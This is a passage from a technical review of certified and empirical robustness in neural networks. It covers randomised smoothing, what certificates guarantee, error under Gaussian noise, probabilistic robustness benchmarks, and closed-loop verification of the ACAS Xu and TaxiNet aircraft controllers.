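Neighbouring video frames were a partial exception. Taori and colleagues scored each classifier on its worst frame in a short stretch of video, where the changes between frames resemble small perturbations. Networks trained against attacks beat the trend by 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But they started from lower accuracy, and on the first dataset they still scored 8.5 points below comparable networks without that training. Attack training did better on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects,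 where one attack-trained network beat the trend by 22.7 points and its counterpart without that training by 5.7. Larger and more varied training data helped most broadly, but in the best case it only narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Taori and colleagues measured accuracy. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured certificates, and they used a method called randomised smoothing that works on larger networks than exact verifiers can handle. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, and lets the network vote. If the leading class wins at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $p_B$, the outcome of the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

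$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Because a finite sample of votes only estimates the shares, the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

Sun and colleagues averaged the certified radius over test images, counting a wrong prediction as zero. With the basic training method, the average fell from 0.600 on clean ImageNet images to 0.256 on corrupted ones. It was 0.385 for noise, pixelation and compression, but 0.155 for fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast. Much of this difference comes from training with random noise, which changes each pixel separately. The network learns to ignore fine-grained disturbances, but fog changes large areas smoothly.

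The certificates on foggy images remain valid, since each still covers the ball around the foggy image. The average falls because the radii shrink and more predictions are wrong, and the metric does not separate these two causes. Sun and colleagues proposed adding training images with randomly altered frequencies and penalizing inconsistent predictions. This raised the average on corrupted ImageNet images to about 0.40. The penalty with ordinary noise had already reached 0.395, so the altered images added almost nothing there, though they helped somewhat more on CIFAR-10.

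Certified training also had mixed effects when Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 corruptions absent from the training data. It greatly helped with some corruptions and clearly hurt with others, including brightness. A network's rank in certified accuracy did not predict its rank on corrupted images, so choosing the network with the most certificates would not reliably have given the one that handles natural changes best.

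A verifier can check a natural change directly if the change can be described mathematically. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark that joins two networks. The first takes an MNIST digit and a few numbers that encode a shear, and draws the slanted digit, which the second then classifies. A verifier can then check every shear within a range, even though the slanted digit may be far from the original in pixel distance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports such a test for shear on 100 correctly classified images. The verifier certified 76 of them at a perturbation size of 0.1 and only 4 at 0.2. These proofs cover only the images that the first network can draw, so their value depends on how accurately it imitates real shear.

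### Stable predictions and correct predictions

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared two ways of spotting a network's errors: the stability of its predictions under small image changes, and its own confidence. They applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and scored how stable the prediction was. Over 201 evaluations, the stability score was worse on average than confidence at detecting errors on clean images in every family of networks, although it took far more computation.

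Their explanation starts from the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the scores when the image changes. For the label to flip, some rival class must overtake the winner, so the winner's loss and the rival's gain must together amount to at least $\gamma$. The sum of two numbers is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives

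$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin, which can be measured on the unchanged image, and on how far the scores move. Stability can add information only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. On clean images there was little difference, as the scores moved further for the wrong prediction in 51.5% of such comparisons, against 50% expected by chance.

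Kalita and Singh turn the inequality into a statistical certificate. They measure how much the scores move on a set of unlabelled images, use this to set a threshold, and certify any new image whose margin exceeds it. The probability that an image is certified but its predicted class flips under one of the six changes stays below a chosen level, and this limit held in all 84 runs. The certificate covers only these mild changes, not changes chosen by an attacker, and the new images must resemble those used to set the threshold.

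That last condition often fails outside the laboratory. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a related statistical guarantee, with a target of 90%, on corrupted ImageNet images. The success rate fell further below the target as the corruption grew stronger. Versions that allow for a shift of a chosen size did better, but they also weakened. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the average error under the new conditions by combining a proved limit on a network's sensitivity with a limit on how far the inputs have moved. The bound assumes that labels still relate to inputs as before, which nobody can check with unlabelled data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) also restricts its formal guarantees to the distribution used for certification.

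Kalita and Singh also describe networks for retinal scans whose predictions were often stable but wrong. This was partly because the training and test data had different mixes of diagnoses, and correcting for that removed about 40% of the gap between stability and accuracy. The rest of the gap remained even when they trained the whole network on retinal images.

### What a certificate establishes about an unlabelled image

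Cullen and colleagues treat the difference between stability and correctness as a security problem. In a paper whose title begins with the word "Position", Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers usually describe a certificate as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. What it bounds is

$$r^*(x) = \inf\{\, \|x - x'\| : F(x') \ne F(x) \,\},$$

the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, whatever the true label. If an attacker has already altered $x$ so that the network misclassifies it, the altered image can carry a certificate too, and the nearest change of label may then be the way back to the right answer.

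Their extreme example is a network that gives the same class 75% of the votes on every image. The smoothing formula above therefore certifies every image with a radius of about $0.67\sigma$, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, 90% of these certified predictions are wrong.

Defenders of certification are right that a certificate rules out every attack within its radius, which no ordinary defence does. They are also right that the constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of only 10%, because wrong predictions do not count. Cullen and colleagues grant that partial protection is still protection, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards.

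The first reply also holds for an unlabelled image if the attack is small enough. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most $\varepsilon$, and the user receives an image with a certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ or more. The unaltered original lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same label. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who can move the image further, although Leino and colleagues' result on distances shows that turning one certified image into another with a different label takes a move of more than $2\varepsilon$. Small rotations and shifts can easily exceed that distance.

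The second reply does not carry over to use, where labels are missing. A user wants to know how often certified predictions are right, which is

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{certified}] = \frac{\text{certified accuracy}}{\text{certified accuracy} + \text{share of inputs certified but wrong}}.$$

Certified accuracy leaves out the second term of the denominator, the misclassified images that have certificates. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255 and misclassified 16.46% of the test images. The share of its certified predictions that are right could be anywhere from 80%, if all the misclassified images have certificates, to 100%, if none do. Developers could report the missing number by running the verifier on misclassified test images as well. That number would apply only to images from the same source. The share of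 certified mistakes could be higher on retinal scans from a different mix of patients or on photographs taken in fog.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model. They doubt that a certificate can reveal whether an image has been attacked. Adversarial images may tend to have smaller certified radii because they lie close to a boundary between classes, but no theorem guarantees this. Kalita and Singh's experiments give this heuristic some indirect support. Their stability score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83 (the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of one attacked and one clean image). Confidence scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacks had made the network overconfident. Attacks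 that also optimised for stability could evade the check, but far fewer of them changed the label.

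## How the error rate under noise limits the distance to the nearest error

A classifier's error rate under random noise describes its typical behaviour, while the distance from an input to the nearest error describes its worst case. A geometric theorem connects the two for Gaussian noise. If a classifier gets even a small share of noisy images wrong, most of the noisy images it gets right are very close to an error.

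### The isoperimetric bound

Take an image $x_0$ with $n$ pixel values and make noisy copies of it by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value. Assume that every copy keeps the true label of $x_0$. Let $E$ be the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu$ be the probability that a noisy copy falls in $E$.

Suppose first that $E$ is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance $t$ from $x_0$. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, so $\mu = \Phi(-t/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $E$ form a larger half-space whose boundary is $\varepsilon$ closer to $x_0$. A noisy copy falls in it with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma)$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that half-spaces are the extreme case: any other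 set with the same probability gains at least as much when it is enlarged by $\varepsilon$. Writing $d(x, E)$ for the distance from a noisy copy $x$ to the nearest error, this gives, for every possible $E$,

$$\Pr\big[\, d(x, E) \le \varepsilon \,\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The right-hand side reaches one half at $\varepsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So for any classifier with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error.

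This distance is $2.33\sigma$ at an error rate of 1% and $6.0\sigma$ at an error rate of one in a billion. The noise itself has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or about $388\sigma$ for a 224 × 224 colour image. So even at one error in a billion, a further change about 1.5% as long as the noise is enough to turn most noisy copies into errors. Doubling the limit to $12\sigma$ would require an error rate of about $2 \times 10^{-33}$.

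The theorem limits the distance to the nearest error from the noisy copies, not from the clean image $x_0$. A classifier that is right everywhere within $389.6\sigma$ of $x_0$ and wrong everywhere beyond errs on about 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is then only about $1.6\sigma$ from the nearest error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is nearly $390\sigma$ from it. A classifier could also be wrong at every point within $2.33\sigma$ of $x_0$ except $x_0$ itself, and no test with noisy copies would reveal it, because the chance of drawing such a short noise vector is below $10^{-300{,}000}$. The distance from clean images to the nearest error therefore has to be measured.

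### Distances in trained networks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made such measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran an attack to find the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary were flat, that error would be at 2.33 times the noise level, and most images were close to this prediction. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.1$, for instance, the predicted distance is 0.23, whereas typical noise has length 5.54.

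The distance predicted from the error rate can still be badly wrong for a single image. The model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A second attack, which could target any wrong class, found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also started attacks from the noisy copies, where the theorem applies. In five networks, the nearest errors they found were almost as far away as the theorem allows. Attacks can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter. On this evidence, the errors are about as close as the error rates under noise would suggest, and the networks' boundaries have no strange shape that needs explaining.

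In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had earlier studied an artificial task in which the data distribution is known exactly. The classifier must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For one error in 10 million, this bound is 0.23. Their ReLU network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

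Lowering the average error rate therefore looks like an unpromising way to remove nearby errors. A lower rate raises the upper limit on the distance to the nearest error very slowly, and the actual distance may be smaller than the limit. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with heavy noise of $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate must be below $10^{-15}$ before the limit exceeds 5, and people can barely see changes smaller than that in an ImageNet picture. Networks have far higher error rates. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images with $\sigma = 0.15$, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

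Reducing the error rate to exactly zero would remove the limit on the distance to the nearest error, and Gilmer and colleagues achieved this on the spheres. They used a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, with 500 coefficients that show whether any errors exist. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary. With a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its coefficients were outside the correct range and adversarial examples existed. When they started training from a perfect boundary, the average loss, which was the training objective, kept falling even as the worst case got worse, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors.

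### Natural images

The theorem assumes that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which photographs do not. A photograph with strong noise added does not resemble those in an ordinary collection, so a result proved for noisy copies may not hold for clean ones. Strong enough noise also destroys a picture's content, so the assumption that every noisy copy keeps its label fails.

Other versions of the argument do not require the model to make any errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises work showing that if a class fills less than half of the input space, a tiny mean square change can push most of its members out of the class. The result depends on how the inputs are distributed in the space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that real data may lie closer to a structured low-dimensional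 surface than to a uniform sphere, and concludes that such geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

MNIST provides a counterexample to the observed link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. Ford and colleagues examined a well-known network that other researchers had trained against attacks. It withstood small changes to each pixel, apparently by rounding pixel values towards black or white, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. The link was more consistent on colour images. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that attackers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy under noise. A noise test, which takes little compute, can therefore raise doubts about a defence, but passing it does not show that the defence resists attacks.

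### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the voting method that Sun and colleagues used to certify corrupted images, turns an error rate under noise into a worst-case guarantee. It does so by replacing the base network $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the winner of the vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[ f(x + \eta) = c \big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

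Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius formula given earlier. If the leading class has at least a share $p$ of the votes, all its rivals together have at most $1 - p$, and the formula reduces to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof bounds how quickly the leading class can lose votes as the input moves. When $x$ moves by $\delta$, all its noisy copies move by $\delta$ too. Among all base networks that give the leading class a share $p$ at $x$, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $R$. A class with 99% of the votes at $x$ therefore keeps at least 91% at distance $\sigma$, 63% at $2\sigma$ and a majority up to $2.33\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues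 also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$ than its vote shares.

The distance $2.33\sigma$ is thus an upper bound in one result and a lower bound in the other. If the base network $f$ errs on 1% of noisy copies, most noisy copies lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error. If 99% of the copies agree, the prediction of $g$ does not change within $2.33\sigma$ of the clean image. Half-spaces are the extreme case in both proofs, and if $f$ has a single flat boundary, $f$ and $g$ are the same classifier. Otherwise $f$ may have errors right next to the clean image, but they take up so little of the noise distribution that they hardly affect the vote.

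Cohen and colleagues estimate the vote shares in four steps:

1. Run 100 noisy copies through $f$ and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class. Reusing the first sample would favour a class that had led by luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on the class's true share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. To support a share of 99%, about 99.1% of the copies have to agree.
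4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Nobody knows the distribution of inputs in use, which was one of the difficulties described at the start, but this procedure relies only on the distribution of the noise, which the defender generates. The 0.1% is the maximum chance, for each image, that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate, and an attacker who has no control over the random numbers cannot raise it. Across 50,000 images, it still allows for up to 50 false certificates on average. As Cullen and colleagues stress, even a valid certificate does not show that the label is right.

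Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 pictures at more than 1,500 processor-hours. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the procedure certifies a radius of no more than about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying $6\sigma$ would require about 7 billion copies, all in agreement, which would take roughly three months per picture at the same speed. Predicting without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstains on 12% of pictures.

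Raising $\sigma$ also enlarges the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise. On 500 ImageNet pictures, the best smoothed classifier for a Euclidean radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the best one had a certified accuracy of 12% and an ordinary accuracy of 44%. With pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting every value by a third of one brightness step changes a picture by a distance of 0.5. No other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures at the time.

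Good results also require a base network trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that this training lowers accuracy and that many existing networks therefore can't be certified as they are. *RRISE* reduces the amount of sampling by training a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrating its predictions once. Like Kalita and Singh's certificate, this works only if new images resemble those used for calibration.

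An attacker can also exploit the abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, which may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier usually abstains. The certificate remains valid because the winner of the exact vote has not changed, but the user gets no answer.

### Probabilistic robustness

A developer can also keep the original network and ask only that it withstand most small changes. For an input $x$ with label $y$, and random changes $\delta$ of size at most $\gamma$, probabilistic robustness is

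$$\mathrm{PR}(x, \gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[ f(x + \delta) = y \big].$$

This typical-case quantity applies to a single input, so it does not measure how often the network fails across all the inputs it receives in use.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed training for robustness to most changes instead of all. Their method minimises the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the random changes. This is the ordinary average when $\rho = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\rho$ shrinks towards zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* states that, in the high-dimensional settings it analyses, tolerating a few failures does not lower accuracy on unaltered inputs below that of the best possible classifier. Training this way needs the same number of examples as ordinary training, whereas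 robustness to every change can require arbitrarily many.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared such methods across 229 networks. Their results for one network design on CIFAR-10 include the following.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mean PR, $\gamma = 0.03$ (%) | Mean PR, $\gamma = 0.12$ (%) | Accuracy under strong attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.00 |
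| With random noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.02 |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 0.00 |
| Against attacks | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 49.18 |
| Against attacks, aimed at PR | 86.35 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 47.39 |

The two probabilistic robustness (PR) columns cover only images that the network originally classified correctly. On these images, the noise-trained network resisted 99.12% of the random changes, and for 94.9% of the images it resisted at least 99% of the changes around them. But under the attack it classified only 0.02% of test images correctly, so high PR gave almost no protection against an attacker.

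Attack training improved both measures, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have little practical need for separate methods aimed at random changes. However, attack training also lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points and widened the gap between performance on training and test images. Zhang and colleagues found that training with conditional value at risk took 61 seconds per pass through the data, against 30 for standard attack training, whereas Robey and colleagues had reported that it needed considerably less computation than attack training. The comparison depends on how many random changes the method samples and how many steps the attack takes.

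*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents a method that improves robustness to random changes but gives up some protection against attacks. It generates adversarial examples and gives the most extreme ones less weight. On CIFAR-10, with random changes of scale 0.2, this raised probabilistic robustness from 77.0% under standard adversarial training to 80.6%. Accuracy under a standard attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. This trade-off makes sense for a camera whose only disturbance is sensor noise, but not for a system that people have a reason to fool.

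Even an attacker without access to the weights can exploit a small failure probability by trying repeatedly. If 1% of random changes to an image cause an error, 300 independent tries have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who can compute gradients can use them to search for errors instead of trying changes at random. Smoothing avoids this problem within its radius because users receive the result of the vote, whereas a high PR score leaves them with the original network and its rare errors.

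The type of random change matters even without an attacker. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.1$, which raised its average accuracy on one type of noise from 59% to 92%. But on images with severely altered contrast, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 86% for a network trained without the noise.

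## Aircraft controllers: correct single responses and unsafe flights

A classifier handles each image separately, but a controller's output changes the inputs it receives next. A series of individually reasonable commands can therefore end in a collision, and a system can recover from a single bad command. Researchers have studied this difference in two aircraft systems: ACAS Xu, whose networks receive a few numbers, and TaxiNet, which receives camera images.

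### The ACAS Xu networks

In ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance prototype, 45 neural networks replace the original lookup table and take up about a thousandth of the space. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft reaches the same altitude as the other aircraft, called the intruder (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Once a second, the chosen network advises a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or no action, reported as "clear of conflict".

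Most proofs about these networks, including those made with Reluplex, concern single responses, such as advising a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Developers still test their verifiers on such properties, and the ACAS Xu networks were among the benchmarks in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. None of these proofs rules out a collision, because the turn may come too late or the next advice may undo it.

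### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the complete system avoids collisions. They assumed, in the system's favour, that its sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once, that both aircraft keep a constant speed, and that the intruder flies straight. "Collision" here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Every flight starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

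Bak and Tran's method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. Every situation in one grid cell then gets the same advice, so they can run the network once per cell instead of reasoning about its weights. They call the result the quantized system. Its advice can differ from that of the original network, which receives exact values.

The search starts from the collisions and works backwards. At the coarsest setting, Bak and Tran divided all possible collision states into

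$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

parts. The factors count squares of position, ranges of own speed, ranges of intruder speed, headings, previous advisories, and whether the aircraft are flying level or closing vertically. For each part, the program computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the grid cells in that set, keeps the cells where they would have given the advice that leads to the collision, and goes back another second. If no cells remain, that part of the collision states is unreachable. If the program gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete flight that ends in a collision.

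Such a flight might exist only because of the rounding, so the program replays it with the original networks. If the replay is safe, the program makes the grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof for some quantized system or a collision in the original one.

With the original networks, the program usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the intruder came into range at 1,113 feet per second while the system's own aircraft was flying at 140. The networks advised right turns from the moment the intruder was in range, yet the aircraft ended up 309 feet apart. Checking each response on its own would reveal nothing obviously wrong. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have left enough time to turn.

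In another case, the system caused the collision. The intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the system's own aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving out of the intruder's path. The system then advised a right turn and kept the aircraft turning for nearly a minute, until the two were 254 feet apart. Given the starting positions and speeds Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight.

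These speeds are extreme, since 1,100 feet per second is close to the speed of sound at sea level. But the search also found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end of that flight, the advice jumped from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

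### The restricted proof

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for a fast aircraft. The proof succeeded for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, with positions rounded to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. It involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the speed range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

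The proof covers the quantized system, so it would apply to an aircraft whose software did the same rounding, but not to one that ran the original networks on exact values. Bak and Tran suggest that this rounding could help with certification, because the system would behave like a large lookup table. It would still need far less memory than the original table.

The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets of states is a standard way to close this gap. The gap does not affect the collisions they found.

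Few unmanned aircraft fly in the proved range, which starts at about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. Other researchers had earlier used 227 processor-hours to prove a simpler, related system safe with its own aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Bak and Tran's method proved the quantized ACAS Xu safe at the same two speeds in about a minute. These speeds are more ordinary, but the proof covers only that one pair.

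### Random encounters and real ones

Bak and Tran also tested how often random simulation finds these collisions. They drew starting angles and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range and simulated a batch of 1.5 million encounters, then repeated this 100 times. In level flight, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million, because the aircraft must also meet horizontally at the moment they reach the same altitude.

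In the level-flight collisions, the system's own aircraft flew at 133 feet per second on average and the intruder at 998. One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures. In the 150 million level-flight simulations, the system's own aircraft never collided while flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882.

The rate of one in 88,000 depends on how the encounters were sampled, so it does not estimate how often the system would fail in service. Uniform sampling makes every speed in the range equally likely and chooses each aircraft's speed and direction independently, whereas real traffic follows routes and consists of particular types of aircraft. Own speeds between 100 and 200 feet per second make up one eleventh of the sampled range, but the reported mean of 133 and standard deviation of 43 imply that at least 70% of the level-flight collisions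 fell in that band. If a fleet flew only at those speeds and nothing else changed, its collision rate would be roughly 8 to 11 times as high. If it always flew faster than 452 feet per second, these simulations would have produced no collisions.

The 1.5 million simulated encounters in the earlier certification work were closer to an operational profile. They came from a statistical model of air traffic, with sensor noise and changing manoeuvres, and gave a collision probability of about $10^{-4}$. This is higher than the uniform figure, but the two simulations used different encounters and different noise, so we can learn little about the networks by comparing them.

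Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce collisions in simulation. Bak and Tran object that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the tail chase above. Their result does not show that the prototype does more harm than good, because that depends on how common such encounters are. But it identifies a fault that engineers can fix without knowing how often it occurs.

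### Describing runway images with a generative model

ACAS Xu can be analysed in this way because its inputs follow from the positions and speeds of two aircraft. A camera image also depends on light, weather and marks on the ground. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system may receive.

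Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, proposed using a generative model as that description. Such a model turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and "every realistic image" then becomes "every image that the model can produce". For a generator $G_c$ that draws digits of class $c$, they call a classifier $F$ correct up to $\delta$ if

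$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[\, F(G_c(z)) = c \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

They also defined a version in which the prediction must stay correct for all small changes to $z$. Checking it would take tens of thousands of local robustness proofs, which was too slow for them to use in comparing classifiers.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a closed-loop system. Its lead author, Sydney Katz, is not the Katz who led Reluplex. The controller steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

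To describe the images, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that fool a discriminator, which learns to tell them from the training images. This generator's four inputs are $p$, $\theta$ and two latent variables. The latent variables have no assigned meaning, but they should capture what can vary while $p$ and $\theta$ stay the same, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator so that verifiers could handle it.

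Joining the small generator $G$ to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. Writing $u$ for the steering angle that the controller computes from an image, a verifier found limits for each cell $C$ such that

$$\phi_{\min} \le u\big(G(p, \theta, z)\big) \le \phi_{\max} \quad \text{for all } (p, \theta) \in C \text{ and } z \in [-0.8,\, 0.8]^2.$$

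Combining these limits with the equations of motion gives the set of cells that the aircraft could reach next, and repeating the step covers a whole journey. The proof guarantees that an aircraft starting on the runway with a small heading error never leaves the runway. From any starting position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft pointing outwards near the edge, which probably have too little room to turn.

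### Real images that the generator misses

The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. The generator may produce images that no camera would take, which makes the proof harder than necessary. It may also miss images that a camera does take, and the proof does not cover those.

Katz and colleagues encountered both problems. The latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1, but after the first verification results, they found that images near the ends of this range often had flaws. They therefore cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the square of latent values. A second small generator, trained directly as a GAN, produced only images between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would have left out much of the runway, and might have been easier as a result.

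To look for missing images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce at the same position and heading. By this measure, cutting the latent range did little harm, and the generator in the proof came closer to the training images than the second one. But the proof doesn't cover a real image that is merely close to a generated one. If the distance is at most $r$, a proof would have to cover every image within $r$ of the generated ones, which means adding local robustness. They left this to future work.

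The training images also limit what we can learn from the distances. They all came from a simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to later work. A generator can therefore match these images perfectly without being able to produce an image of a wet runway at dusk.

Fijalkow and Gupta's experiments on digits suggest how much the choice of generator can matter. Three ordinary classifiers were about 99.8% accurate on the MNIST test set. They scored between 98.9% and 99.4% on images from a generator trained on the same kind of digits, but only 92.8% to 93.8% when the generator was also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of these errors may come from flawed images, since five people who looked at 100 generated digits judged four unrecognisable or wrong. Two generators trained on separate halves of one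 collection gave similar results, so the kind of training data seems to matter more than the particular sample.

### Failure probabilities from measured errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, which avoided modelling images. They studied a larger network for the same task, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which guides aircraft on taxiways using colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. To estimate the probabilities, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it mistook each position or heading for another.

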